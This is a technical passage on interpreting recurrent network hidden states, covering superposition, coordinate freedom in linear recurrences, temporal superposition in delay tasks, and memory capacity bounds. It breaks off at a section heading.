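Real networks have many more than two dimensions. In a state of 600 units, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√600, or 0.04, so thousands of features can share the space with little interference between any two. But the interference adds up. With twenty other features present at value 1, the typical error in a simple linear readout is about 0.18. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map that reads every combination of $k$ active features needs a width that grows almost as fast as $k^2$. A decoder that searches for the smallest set of features that could explain the state can work with a width roughly proportional to $k$, apart from a logarithmic factor. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) gives a reason interference might stay local. It proves that if the features in such a toy model use up all the available capacity,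 they must separate into groups at right angles to each other, so each feature interferes only with others in its own group.

Superposition does not require a nonlinear recurrence, because the readout can supply the nonlinearity. Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs under Memory Demands*, trained networks with a linear recurrence and a ReLU readout to repeat their input after a delay. With no delay, the task is the same as the one Elhage and colleagues used, and the pentagon reappears. (With a delay, features of different ages also compete for the same dimensions.)

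Demonstrating superposition in a trained network requires showing that a single decoder can accurately read more features than the state has dimensions. Labelling polysemantic units or finding two features whose directions overlap is not enough. Shi and colleagues cite 2024 work by Lecomte and colleagues in which the random starting weights caused several features to end up on the same unit, although there were enough units for each to have its own. Counting features is difficult because they are usually unknown, so researchers have to estimate them from the states, for example with sparse autoencoders. Nobody has yet measured how much a shortage of dimensions, rotation and accidents of training each contribute to the polysemanticity in a trained model.

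### Units that respond to combinations

A unit may also respond to *good* unless *not* comes before it. Let $a$ be 1 if *good* has occurred and $b$ be 1 if *not* has occurred, and let the unit's value be $u = a(1 - b)$. It is 1 for *good* alone and 0 in the other three cases. This value cannot be written as a sum of separate contributions from the two words, $k + \alpha a + \beta b$. The case with neither word would require $k = 0$, *good* alone would require $\alpha = 1$, and *not* alone would require $\beta = 0$. The sum would then be 1 when both words occur, but $u$ is 0.

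The same reasoning gives a test. Run the network on four texts that differ only in whether they contain each word, and compute

$$u(\text{both}) - u(\text{good}) - u(\text{not}) + u(\text{neither})$$

The result is 0 for any sum, including the units in the rotated code and the single unit $a - b$. It is −1 for the unit that responds to *good* except after *not*. The expected response would not show this difference clearly. If one *good* in ten follows *not*, that unit's expected response to *good* is 0.9, which looks like a plain response to *good*.

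In neuroscience, a neuron tuned to several variables has mixed selectivity, and the selectivity is nonlinear if the variables' effects on its response are not additive. *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* gives the usual criterion for nonlinearity, a significant interaction in an analysis of variance, which is a statistical version of the four-text test. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013) analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that had to remember sequences of objects. They could decode each aspect of the task from the population even after removing single neurons' selectivity for it. They also argued that nonlinear mixing lets readout neurons compute more functions.

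There are 16 ways to assign yes or no to the four combinations of $a$ and $b$ above. A readout that applies a threshold to a weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ can produce all of them except "exactly one of the two" and its opposite. If the unit $u$ is also available, the readout can produce all 16 with suitable weights, because $b - a + 2u$ equals 1 when exactly one word is present and 0 otherwise.

Researchers disagree about how common nonlinear mixing is in the brain. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* found only a limited amount in the two areas it compared. Mixing is common in recurrent networks, but the measured amount depends on how mixing is defined. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* reports that 21.6% of the units in a trained network responded to both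 task rules and sensory stimuli. It counts any unit that responds differently to different values of each variable, without testing for interactions, so a rotated code would qualify. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* tested for interactions in a reservoir, a recurrent network with random, untrained internal weights, and found them in 99.9% of 1,000 units.

A result that high suggests the test is too easy to pass. In a tanh network, squashing alone can produce an interaction. If each of two words adds 1 to a unit before tanh, the unit's value is 0 with neither word, 0.76 with either one and 0.96 with both. The test gives 0.96 − 0.76 − 0.76 + 0 = −0.56, even though the words only push the unit in the same direction. But tanh can also turn a sum into a proper combination detector. The unit $\tanh(4a - 4b - 2)$ is 0.96 for *good* without *not* and −0.96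 or lower in the other three cases.

So the size and form of an interaction are more informative than its statistical significance. In the detector, *good* raises the unit by 1.93 when *not* is absent and by 0.04 when it is present. The clearest case is a word that raises a unit in one context and lowers it in another. Squashing a sum cannot produce that, because tanh always increases with its input. (Some other process has to be involved, though it could be the ordinary decay of an earlier value.)

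A unit that responds to a combination of tokens may still be easy to interpret. If we count "praise that has not been negated" as a feature, the unit that responds to *good* without *not* has one simple meaning. It looks complicated only when we describe it in terms of single tokens.

### Changing the coordinates of a linear recurrence

The tests so far treat units as things worth describing. In a linear recurrence, the choice of units is arbitrary as far as inputs and outputs are concerned. Take

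$$s_t = A s_{t-1} + B x_t, \qquad y_t = C s_t$$

where $y_t$ is the output. Choose any invertible matrix $S$ and define a new state $z_t = S s_t$. Since $s_{t-1} = S^{-1} z_{t-1}$,

$$z_t = S A s_{t-1} + S B x_t = (S A S^{-1})\, z_{t-1} + (S B)\, x_t, \qquad y_t = (C S^{-1})\, z_t$$

This is another linear recurrence, with the matrices $SAS^{-1}$, $SB$ and $CS^{-1}$. If it starts from $z_0 = S s_0$, it gives the same output as the original at every step for every input. *Lecture Notes on Control System Theory and Design* (2020) derives the same result for continuous-time systems. The result also holds when the matrices change from step to step, as *Context-Selective State Space Models* (2025) notes, so making $A$, $B$ and $C$ depend on the token does not by itself remove the freedom to choose $S$.

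For example, suppose unit 1 counts occurrences of *dogs*, unit 2 counts occurrences of *bark*, and the outputs are the two counts. After "dogs dogs bark" the state is (2, 1). If $S$ replaces the units with their sum and their difference, the state becomes (3, 1). The new readout takes half the sum and half the difference of the new units, which gives (2, 1) again. The first network has a *dogs* unit and the second has a total-count unit, but both produce the same outputs for every input, so input-output behaviour alone cannot determine what the units of a linear recurrence mean.

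Engineers use this freedom. *Deep Learning-based Approaches for State Space Models* (2024) describes how a change of coordinates puts the matrix of an early state-space model into a form that takes less computation, so ease of calculation determined what that model's units were.

An invertible change of coordinates $S$ preserves the number of dimensions and whatever can be read linearly from the hidden state, but it generally changes the overlaps between directions. For example, a suitable $S$ can make the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which have an overlap of 0.6, perpendicular, but no $S$ can make five directions in a plane all perpendicular to one another. So in a purely linear recurrence, having more features than dimensions is a property of the network, while the size of an overlap depends partly on the chosen coordinates.

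### What singles out some coordinates

In a plain tanh network, $z_t = S h_t$ obeys

$$z_t = S \tanh(W S^{-1} z_{t-1} + V x_t)$$

For this to be a tanh network again, there must be a matrix $M$ with $S \tanh(u) = \tanh(M u)$ for every $u$. Near zero, $\tanh(u) \approx u - u^3/3$, and comparing the first-order terms gives $M = S$. Now suppose that a row of $S$ has two nonzero entries, $p$ and $q$. That row would require

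$$p \tanh(u_1) + q \tanh(u_2) = \tanh(p u_1 + q u_2)$$

The right side has a term in $u_1^2 u_2$ and the left side has none, so $p$ or $q$ must be zero. If $p$ is the remaining nonzero entry, matching the third-order terms gives $p = p^3$, so $p$ is 1 or −1. The only changes allowed are therefore reordering the units and flipping their signs.

Albertini and Sontag, in *Uniqueness of Weights for Recurrent Nets*, prove a stronger result for networks with an elementwise nonlinearity and a linear output. Under mild conditions, two such networks with the same input-output behaviour must have the same weights, apart from the order and signs of their hidden units. *Neural network identifiability for a family of sigmoidal nonlinearities* (2019) discusses a similar theorem by Fefferman for tanh networks without recurrence. These theorems cover continuous inputs. A language model receives only a finite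 set of token vectors, so its behaviour on text might constrain its weights less.

With ReLU, doubling a unit's input doubles its output, so one can rescale any unit by a positive number and compensate in its outgoing weights. Flipping the sign no longer works, because ReLU treats positive and negative numbers differently. In *Functional vs. parametric equivalence of ReLU networks*, Phuong and Lampert prove that reordering and positive rescaling are the only general changes that preserve the function of non-recurrent networks in which no layer is wider than the one before it.

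The gates in an LSTM also restrict the choice of coordinates. The forget gate multiplies each cell by its own number. If we rotated two cells whose forget gates were 0.9 and 0.5, each rotated cell would depend on the previous values of both, which a forget gate cannot express. The gates therefore rule out mixing cells, and the tanh functions fix their scale, so again we can change only the cells' order and signs.

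A state-space model with a diagonal matrix $A_t$ also multiplies each unit by its own number, without any squashing. Take two units that retain 0.9 and 0.5 of their values at each step. A 45° rotation turns their matrix into

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.7 \end{pmatrix}$$

The outputs are the same, but each unit now feeds into the other. Provided the units retain different amounts, the original coordinates are the only ones, apart from reordering and rescaling, in which each unit depends only on its own past. In Mamba-2 a single number multiplies the whole old state, so $S$ cancels out of $S(\alpha_t I)S^{-1}$ and the decay is the same in all coordinates. An elementwise function elsewhere in the layer, for instance in the computation of $B_t$, could still distinguish some coordinates from others.

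Rochau (2026) states in *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* that one fixed change of coordinates makes every transition matrix diagonal exactly when each matrix can be diagonalised and any two give the same product in either order. Mamba and its two successors satisfy this condition, although Mamba-3 needs complex numbers, so a preferred coordinate there corresponds to a pair of real units. DeltaNet and RWKV-7, two other recurrent designs, generally do not satisfy it, so no fixed choice of units makes every unit evolve independently.

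This argument requires fixed coordinates. Rochau also shows that coordinates which vary with the text can turn invertible transitions into ones that change nothing. For example, if every unit's value halves at each step, we can multiply the state by $2^t$ at step $t$. The stored values then never fade. Instead, each new token enters with a larger weight, and the readout weights shrink.

### Why a preferred unit may still be hard to interpret

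A preferred coordinate is one that the architecture distinguishes from other directions, but it need not match a feature. Elhage and colleagues hold that asking whether a neuron is interpretable makes sense only if there is a preferred basis, and they stress that features often do not align with one. The two-unit tanh network that reads *dogs* and *bark* is a simple case, since its coordinates are fixed apart from their order and signs, yet both units respond to both words.

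The objection is stronger in a diagonal state-space model. A unit may stand out because it retains 0.9 of its value at each step, but this sets how long the unit holds information, not what the information is about. The corresponding row of $B_t$ can add contributions from plural nouns, quotation marks and anything else that is useful for about that long.

A convincing label for a unit can also be misleading. In a 2021 study cited by Shi and colleagues, Bolukbasi and colleagues looked at the inputs that produce the highest values along random directions. They found coherent patterns among these inputs about as often as they did for trained neurons. A common theme in a unit's top words is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the unit for that theme, or that the unit is a better choice than a random direction.

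Conversely, a representation can have interpretable directions without preferred coordinates. Elhage and colleagues give the example of word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in a language model. Their individual coordinates have no special status, but subtracting the vector for *woman* from the vector for *man* gives a direction for gender.

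## How the trace of a token changes as it ages

Directions in a recurrent state are less stable than those in a set of word embeddings, because the network applies its recurrent matrix to a token's trace at every later step. In the embeddings, the direction for gender stays the same wherever the words occur. The expected response describes only the initial change in the state, when the network reads the word.

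Take the linear recurrence $h_t = W h_{t-1} + V x_t$, starting from zero. Replace $h_{t-1}$ by $W h_{t-2} + V x_{t-1}$, then replace $h_{t-2}$ in the same way, and continue back to the first token. The result is

$$h_t = V x_t + W V x_{t-1} + W^2 V x_{t-2} + \dots = \sum_{s=0}^{t-1} W^s V x_{t-s}$$

A token's age $s$ is the number of steps since the network read it. A token of age $s$ enters the sum through $W^s V$, so the same token generally has a different direction at each age.

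For example, let a network have two units and one kind of token, which is either present with value 1 or absent. The token starts in the direction (1, 0), and at each step $W$ turns the state by 60° and multiplies its length by 0.9. One token then leaves this trace:

| Age | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1.00 | 0.45 | −0.41 | −0.73 | −0.33 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
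| Unit 2 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0 | −0.57 | −0.51 | 0 |

The sign of unit 1's activation depends on how long ago the token arrived. If we labelled the unit from its response to fresh tokens, we would misread −0.73 as the opposite token, when it is the trace of the original token three steps later. By age 6, the trace has rotated full circle and looks the same as a fresh token with value 0.53.

How a trace moves depends on the matrix $W$. If $W$ is diagonal with positive entries, the trace keeps its sign in every unit but gradually turns towards the units that decay most slowly. In Mamba-2, one number multiplies the whole old state, so the trace shrinks without turning. Mamba-3 uses complex numbers, which can rotate a pair of units as in the table.

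### Two kinds of interference

Sharma and colleagues introduced the term temporal superposition for the case where a state must hold features of more ages than it has dimensions. They count the same input at two ages as two features. In the two-unit network, an input at ages 0, 1 and 2 counts as three features in two dimensions, so their directions must overlap. The overlap causes two kinds of error, which are easiest to see without the decay, when every trace keeps length 1.

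Suppose the output should be 1 if a token came two steps ago and 0 otherwise, and the readout vector points in the age-2 direction, (−0.5, 0.87). A token of age 2 gives 1, as it should. The age-1 direction is 60° away, so a token of age 1 gives 0.5 instead of 0. This error is projection interference, in which the readout for one feature also responds to another.

If two tokens are present, with ages 0 and 2, their traces sum to (1, 0) + (−0.5, 0.87) = (0.5, 0.87), which is exactly the state that a single token of age 1 produces. This is composition interference, in which the sum of several features resembles a feature that is absent.

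As with the pentagon of features, subtracting a constant and applying ReLU can remove the first error, but no readout can remove the second. The second error is still there one step later, when the two tokens have ages 1 and 3 and their traces add up to the trace of a single token of age 2.

With the decay of 0.9 restored, the two tokens give (0.60, 0.70) and the single token gives (0.45, 0.78), so a precise enough readout can tell them apart. But if tokens can have any value, two tokens can again produce exactly the same state as one. A value of 0.81 at age 0 plus a value of 1 at age 2 gives the same state as a value of 0.9 at age 1. This also happens with other matrices. By the Cayley–Hamilton theorem, the $N$th power of an $N \times N$ matrix is a weighted sum of its lower powers, so in a linear network with $N$ units and one input signal, the direction at age $N$ is always a weighted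 sum of the directions at younger ages.

### Recalling an input after a fixed delay

Sharma and colleagues used the $k$-delay task to find out which arrangement of directions training produces. At every step, the network must output the input it received $k$ steps earlier and keep the $k$ younger inputs in its state for later. Inputs older than $k$ steps are useless and can only interfere. Most of their networks have two units and receive one number per step.

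Let $r$ be the readout vector, and let the gain $g_s = r^\top W^s V$ be what an input of value 1 adds to the output when its age is $s$. Perfect recall needs a gain of 1 at age $k$ and a gain of 0 at every other age. Suppose that an input is present at each step with probability $p$, independently of all other steps, and that its value when present has mean $\mu$ and mean square $\nu$. For a linear network, the average squared error at any step after the first $k$ is

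$$p\nu\,(g_k - 1)^2 \;-\; 2p^2\mu^2 \sum_{s \neq k} g_s \;+\; p\nu \sum_{s \neq k} g_s^2 \;+\; p^2\mu^2 \sum_{s \neq s'} g_s\, g_{s'}$$

From left to right, the four terms are the error in recalling the right input, a mean correction, the cost of projection interference, and composition interference. The mean correction arises because these networks have no constant term in their output, so a little unwanted output can stand in for the average input. It disappears if the network has a constant term or if the inputs average zero. (Sharma and colleagues call $\nu$ the variance in their main text, but their derivation uses the mean square. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the mean square is 1/3 and the variance is 1/12.)

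Composition interference depends on the signs of the gains. Suppose inputs are present 10% of the time, with values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the gain at age $k$ is 1. If two other ages both have a gain of 0.5, the average error is 0.0179. If one of those gains is −0.5 instead, the error falls to 0.0154, because the two unwanted contributions partly cancel when they occur together. When inputs are present only 1% of the time, the difference shrinks from 16% to about 1.5%. Pairs of ages hardly matter when inputs are rare because their terms in the error contain $p^2$, where $p$ is the probability that an input is present, while the terms for single ages contain $p$.

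Two units can perform the task perfectly with a delay of 1, by passing each input from one unit to the next and then dropping it, but not with a delay of 2. A delay of 2 requires gains of 0 at ages 0 and 1 and a gain of 1 at age 2. In a two-unit linear network, each gain is a fixed weighted sum of the two gains before it, so if the first two are 0, every later gain is 0 too.

The linear networks that Sharma and colleagues trained learned a compromise, a spiral like the one in the table above. In a run with a delay of 3, training first lined up the directions of all ages with the readout, then spread them out in order of age. By step 17,500 the eigenvalues of $W$ were 0.68 ± 0.37i, so each step turned the trace by about 29° and shrank it by about 23%. The researchers also searched systematically through two-unit matrices for delays of 2 and 4, at three levels of sparsity, and the best matrix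 always turned and shrank the state.

The shrinking is necessary in long sequences. The spectral radius of $W$ is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, and in a spiral it is the factor by which the trace shrinks at each step. Sharma and colleagues prove that unless this radius is below 1, the average error grows without limit as the sequence gets longer, apart from exact coincidences among the weights. With a radius of 1 or more, inputs that are no longer needed never fade.

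### A readout that ignores half the space

A ReLU readout sets negative outputs to 0, so the gains at unwanted ages can be negative or 0, as long as only one input is present at a time. Directions that have a negative dot product with the readout vector, which make up half of the space, then cause no projection interference.

The following two-unit network exploits this for a delay of 2. The input starts at (1, 0), each step rotates the state 135° clockwise and halves its length, and the readout vector is (0, 4).

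| Age | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 0 | −1.41 | 1.00 | −0.35 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Output after ReLU | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |

This would be useless as a linear readout, because the gain at age 1 is larger in magnitude than the gain at age 2. After ReLU, the only error up to age 5 is a faint echo at age 5. The trace turns by 270° between ages 0 and 2. Sharma and colleagues trained networks on this task with a ReLU readout and sparse inputs. Their best networks turned the trace by 268° to 274° at three levels of sparsity and by 180° at a fourth.

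The arrangement fails when inputs are frequent. If inputs of ages 1 and 2 are both present with value 1, the network in the table computes 1 − 1.41 = −0.41, and ReLU outputs 0 instead of the correct answer, 1. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this is why networks trained on dense inputs do not use the free half of the space. With a delay of 7, they trained 1,000 networks at each of 200 levels of sparsity and averaged the best 50 at each level. Between ages 0 and 7, the trace turned by about 90° when inputs were frequent and about 270° when they were rare, with an abrupt change between the two.

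The spectral radius also fell as inputs became rarer. In a separate set of networks with the same delay, the best network's spectral radius was 0.91 when inputs were absent 70% of the time and 0.76 when they were absent 99%. A small spectral radius makes the younger inputs large compared with the one due for output, but this does little harm if the younger inputs' gains are negative.

Some results were less regular. With a delay of 5 and inputs absent 70% of the time, the best network rotated the trace by 797°, more than two full turns.

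### Smooth and sharp forgetting

The networks so far have all had a linear recurrence, in which an input that is no longer needed usually fades gradually. Sharma and colleagues call this smooth forgetting. A linear network can also drop an input completely, as the two-unit network for a delay of 1 does, but a network with $N$ units can do so only within $N$ steps of receiving the input.

A recurrence with ReLU can forget sharply after a longer delay. Let $h_t = V x_t + W\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h_{t-1})$, with

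$$V = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -0.5 \\ 1 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

An input of value 1 puts the state at (1, 0). One step later the state is (0, 1), and two steps later it is (−0.5, −0.5). Both units are now negative, so ReLU sets them to zero before the next step, and no trace of the input remains from age 3 onward. With the readout vector (−1, −1), the gains at ages 0 to 3 are −1, −1, 1 and 0. A ReLU on the readout sets the negative values to zero, so the network outputs a single input only at age 2. Without the ReLU in the recurrence, the same weights would produce a false output of 0.25 at age 5.

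Sharma and colleagues found this pattern in the best networks they trained with ReLU in both places. The directions for the younger ages lay in the free half of the space, often squeezed into the quadrant where both units are positive. Inputs disappeared by moving into the negative quadrant.

These were the best runs. Across batches of 1,000 runs, 21% to 54% of networks with a linear recurrence and a ReLU readout met the researchers' rough criteria for the expected arrangement, as did 8% to 31% of networks with ReLU in both the recurrence and the readout. The researchers attribute these low shares to the difficulty of training networks with only two units. The arrangement is therefore better evidence of what a good solution looks like than of what training usually finds.

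### Fewer features for a longer time

When the input has several features at each step, a longer delay leaves less room for each of them. Sharma and colleagues trained two-unit ReLU networks on five features, each present 1% of the time and each slightly less important than the one before. The best networks kept the following:

| Delay | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features kept | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
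| Directions needed (features × ages) | 5 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

The plane never had more than six directions, so networks with a longer delay kept fewer features. A network kept a feature at every age up to the delay or not at all, which makes sense because an input that disappears at age 2 contributes nothing to an output due at age 3. A feature may therefore be missing from a state because the network would have had to hold it for too long, not because the feature is too complex.

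Larger networks partly followed the same pattern. On ten features with a delay of 2, which requires 30 directions, a network with ten units represented all ten features with almost no projection interference. Sharma and colleagues then trained 1,000 networks with 100 units on 75 features, which requires 225 directions. In every run, the gains at the wrong ages were negative on average. The runs with the lowest error had positive average gains at the right age. Some other runs had negative average gains there and so failed at the task. The researchers suspect that ReLU blocked the training signal in the failed runs, because no run had a negative average gain at the right age with a leaky ReLU, which lets a little of each negative value through.

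The evidence from these larger networks is limited. The average gains had the predicted signs, but a negative average at the wrong ages could still include many positive gains. The average gains at the right age were also small, reaching only about 0.06 in the best runs, while accurate recall of all 75 features would require 1. Most features must therefore have been recalled weakly or not at all.

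Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that they studied small networks, assumed that inputs at different steps are independent, and concentrated on inputs that are rarely present. They note that copying an input is simpler than computing something from it. For language, the fixed delay may be the least realistic assumption, because a verb has to agree with its subject whether the subject came two words earlier or ten.

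Preliminary experiments with random delays by Sharma and colleagues suggest that this matters. The network had to start repeating its input when it received a cue, after a delay of up to ten steps. In many networks, the traces for all ages lay along a single line and shrank towards zero, so age changed the length of a trace but not its direction. If language models do the same, a probe fitted to fresh tokens might still work on older ones. But the networks had only two units, too few to do this task perfectly, and Sharma and colleagues warn against reading much into the results.

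### The budget of a linear readout

In 2002, Herbert Jaeger introduced memory capacity, a measure of how much of the past a recurrent state can hold. The network receives independent random numbers, one per step, and for each delay $s$, the best linear readout estimates the number that came $s$ steps ago. Memory capacity is the share of that number's variance that the readout explains, summed over all values of $s$. In a network with $N$ units, it is at most $N$.

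We can choose coordinates for the state in which the units are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, which changes nothing for a linear readout. The share explained for age $s$ is then the sum, over all units, of the squared correlation between the unit and the input of that age. For any single unit, the squared correlations with all past inputs add up to at most 1, because independent inputs account for separate parts of the unit's variance. With $N$ units, the shares for all ages therefore add up to at most $N$.

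The two-unit network that turns its state by 60° and shrinks it by 10% at each step reaches the maximum memory capacity of 2, spread over many ages. The best linear readouts explain 34% of the variance of the current input, 31% for age 1, 28% for age 2, 18% for age 3, and so on, and the shares over all ages add up to 2. A network that copies each input into unit 1 and then moves it to unit 2 has the same capacity, but its readouts explain 100% of the variance for ages 0 and 1 and none for older inputs. Total capacity therefore doesn't show whether a network retains two inputs exactly or ten imprecisely.

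The argument does not assume that the recurrence is linear, so the bound also holds for tanh networks. It does assume that the inputs are independent and the readout is linear. If each number were repeated several times in a row, a readout could often recover several past inputs from a unit that held only the latest one. With sparse inputs, a nonlinear decoder can recover more numbers than there are units, as in other forms of superposition. *Distributed Sequence Memory of Multidimensional Inputs in Recurrent Networks* (2016) analyses random linear networks whose inputs are sparse or statistically dependent. It finds that the number of units must grow in proportion to the input's information rate, but only as a power of the logarithm of the number of input dimensions. Words in a text depend on one another, so the bound of $N$ does not directly limit how many words a state can retain.

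Linear networks do not always reach the bound. According to *Memory of Recurrent Networks* (Ballarin, Grigoryeva and Ortega, 2024), Jaeger showed that the capacity is $N$ exactly when the directions at ages 0 to $N - 1$ are linearly independent, and later work proved that it always equals the number of independent directions among them. If all units decay at the same rate and the update does not rotate the state, a single input signal has the same direction at every age, and the capacity is 1 however many units there are. Ballarin and colleagues also note that many studies have measured capacities in linear networks that disagree with the theorem. If the theorem's assumptions hold, those measurements must be wrong.

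The measurements can disagree with the theory when the directions are independent but almost parallel. For example, if two units retain 0.9 and 0.8 of their values at each step, an input that starts at (1, 1) has the direction (0.9, 0.8) after one step and (0.81, 0.64) after two. These directions are independent, so the capacity is 2, but a readout has to rely on small differences between them, which a little noise or rounding can wipe out.

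Dobson and Ragni (2026), in *Temporal Rank in Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured this kind of alignment. They collected the derivatives of the state with respect to every past input in one matrix and computed its stable rank, which is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. The stable rank ranges from 1, when all the directions are parallel, to $N$, when the matrix responds equally strongly in all $N$ dimensions. It is 1.03 for the two units that retain 0.9 and 0.8, and 1.78 for the network that turns by 60°.

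Dobson and Ragni found that in networks with 200 units, the stable rank levelled off well below 200 within 100 steps. This happened even when the recurrent matrix was a pure rotation, which keeps the influence of old inputs from vanishing or growing. A network can therefore preserve the strength of every past input's trace and still mix the traces in a way that is hard to undo.

Dobson and Ragni's remedy is to divide the state into blocks. At each step the contents of every block move down by one and the new input enters the top block, so an input's age determines its position. This network recalled ten symbols after a gap of 250 steps, while a plain network and a rotating one with the same number of units failed. But they gave it eight units for every step of the sequence, so the state grows with the text. The result therefore doesn't show how to fit a long past into a fixed number of units.

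Memory capacity is also a poor guide to what a nonlinear network does in normal use, because it depends on the size of the inputs. *Memory Capacity of Nonlinear Recurrent Networks* (2025) shows that if the activation function is exactly linear near zero, small enough inputs make the network behave like a linear one with maximal memory. Suppose the function is linear between −0.5 and 0.5, the recurrent matrix shrinks every vector by at least 10%, and no input weight is larger than 1. Inputs no larger than about 0.05 then keep every unit in the linear range. With larger inputs, the same weights may have a different capacity.

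### Reading tokens back from a sum

For words, counting the tokens one can identify is more natural than measuring the variance one can explain. Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2017), in *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks*, calculated that number for networks that give each token a random vector and add up the vectors of everything they read.

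Suppose there are $D$ possible tokens, and each has a vector of $N$ random entries, +1 or −1. At each step the network moves the value of every unit to the next unit, with the last going to the first, and then adds the vector of the new token. A token of age 3 is therefore in the state as its own vector, shifted by three places. To read it:

1. Shift the state back by three places. The token that came three steps ago is now in its original form, while all other tokens are still shifted and look like random noise.
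2. Multiply the result, entry by entry, with the vector of each possible token, and add up the products to get a score for that token.
3. Choose the token with the highest score.

The right token has an average score of $N$, since each of its entries multiplied by itself gives 1. A wrong token has an average score of 0. If the state holds $M$ tokens, the scores vary around these averages with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{NM}$. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

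$$s = \frac{N}{\sqrt{NM}} = \sqrt{\frac{N}{M}}$$

The answer is correct if the right token's score is higher than all $D - 1$ others. Frady and colleagues derive the probability of this as

$$p_{\text{correct}} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\big[\Phi(u + s)\big]^{D-1}\,du \;\approx\; \Big[\Phi\big(s/\sqrt{2}\big)\Big]^{D-1}$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. The approximation on the right treats the comparisons with the wrong tokens as independent and is good when errors are rare.

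With 10,000 units and 27 possible tokens (the letters and the space), an accuracy of 99% requires $s \approx 4.76$, which allows about 440 tokens in one state. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, $s$ must be about 6.7, which allows about 220 words. Any of the 10,000 words can occur at each of the 220 ages, so about 2.2 million directions must be distinguishable in a state of 10,000 units. This is possible only because exactly one word is present at each age. The number of retrievable tokens grows in proportion to the number of units and falls only slowly as the vocabulary grows.

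To read a token from the state, we need to know its age. If we shift the state back by four places instead of three, every score for the token of age 3 is noise, even though the token is equally well preserved. A failed readout using one assumed age is therefore not evidence that the network has lost the token.

In an endless text, a state without decay eventually becomes useless, because the noise keeps growing with $M$ for old and new tokens alike. Frady and colleagues show that decay prevents this. If the network multiplies the old state by $\lambda$ at each step, the signal from a token of age $K$ shrinks to $\lambda^K$, but the noise from all the tokens together stays bounded, and

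$$s(K) = \lambda^K \sqrt{N(1 - \lambda^2)}$$

With 10,000 units, 27 distinct tokens and the best choice of $\lambda$, about 0.997, roughly the last 160 tokens can be read out with at least 99% accuracy. A smaller $\lambda$ makes the most recent tokens clearer but loses older ones sooner. Frady and colleagues found that saturating activation functions have a similar effect, because they also weaken old contents as new ones come in.

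They estimate that such a state can hold at most about half a bit per unit. A recurrent network in which they trained the token vectors did no better. Language models may use their states quite differently, though. The theory assumes that token vectors are unrelated, while trained models give similar vectors to words like *these* and *those*. Such words are harder to tell apart, but confusing them does less harm. A language model also doesn't need to retrieve every word exactly.

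### Memories in order of age

A trained network could in principle avoid moving traces by storing the first item in one set of dimensions and the second in another, and leaving each where it is. Lei, Ito and Bashivan (2024), in *Geometry of naturalistic object representations in recurrent neural network models*, tested whether trained networks do this.

Their networks received sequences of six images of objects and had to classify whether each object matched the one $N$ images earlier in location, identity or category, with $N$ between 1 and 3. A pretrained image network converted each image into a vector and passed it to a plain recurrent network with 512 units, or to an LSTM or GRU with 256. All the recurrent networks reached at least 90% accuracy on new views of familiar objects.

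Lei and colleagues compared three hypotheses. The slot hypothesis is that each object in the sequence has its own subspace (a set of directions within the state) and stays there. The age hypothesis is that all objects of the same age share a subspace, and each object moves from one subspace to the next as new images arrive. The third hypothesis is that objects also move as they age, but each object in the sequence moves through its own separate subspaces.

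They first trained classifiers to read an object's properties from the state at the moment the network saw it, and then applied the same classifiers at later steps. If objects stayed in fixed slots, the classifiers should have kept working, but their accuracy fell sharply. Classifiers trained on the later states could still recover the properties, so the information had moved. (In networks trained on several tasks, the original classifiers did somewhat better at the steps when the network had to compare the old object with a new one. The old object's representation had apparently turned partly back towards its original form, which may make the comparison easier.)

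A classifier trained on the fresh trace of one object in the sequence had almost the same accuracy on the fresh traces of the others, so new objects enter the same subspace whatever their position. This rules out separate subspaces for each object, at least at age 0, and fits the age hypothesis.

To see how traces move, Lei and colleagues looked for the rotation that best turns the classifiers for one step into those for the next. The rotated classifiers were nearly as accurate as newly trained ones, and a rotation estimated from one object also worked for another object at the same age. But the rotation for one step did not work for the step after it. These networks therefore differ from the simple spiral of a linear network whose recurrent matrix is a pure rotation, where the same rotation would carry a trace through every step. In a separate test, pushing the state along a classifier's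 direction changed the network's responses, which supports the claim that the networks use these directions.

The task favours this result because it always requires the object from a certain number of steps back. Lei and colleagues caution that other tasks might produce other strategies, and that they did not test the effect of network size. Their sequences were only six images long.

Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, trained about 80,000 networks to respond to a cue after a delay and describe two mechanisms for holding the cue in memory. In one, the state drifts through a region where it changes very slowly. In the other, it moves around a closed loop, and its position on the loop shows how much time has passed. Pellegrino and Chadwick (2025), in *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations*,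 studied a network that had to recall several items in order. The set of states that the items could produce stretched along the dimension of whichever item was due for recall. In such a network, the same difference between two items affects the state a lot at one step and only a little at another, so how well a probe can read an item depends on when that item is due for recall.

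## Dividing a hidden state among the tokens that produced it

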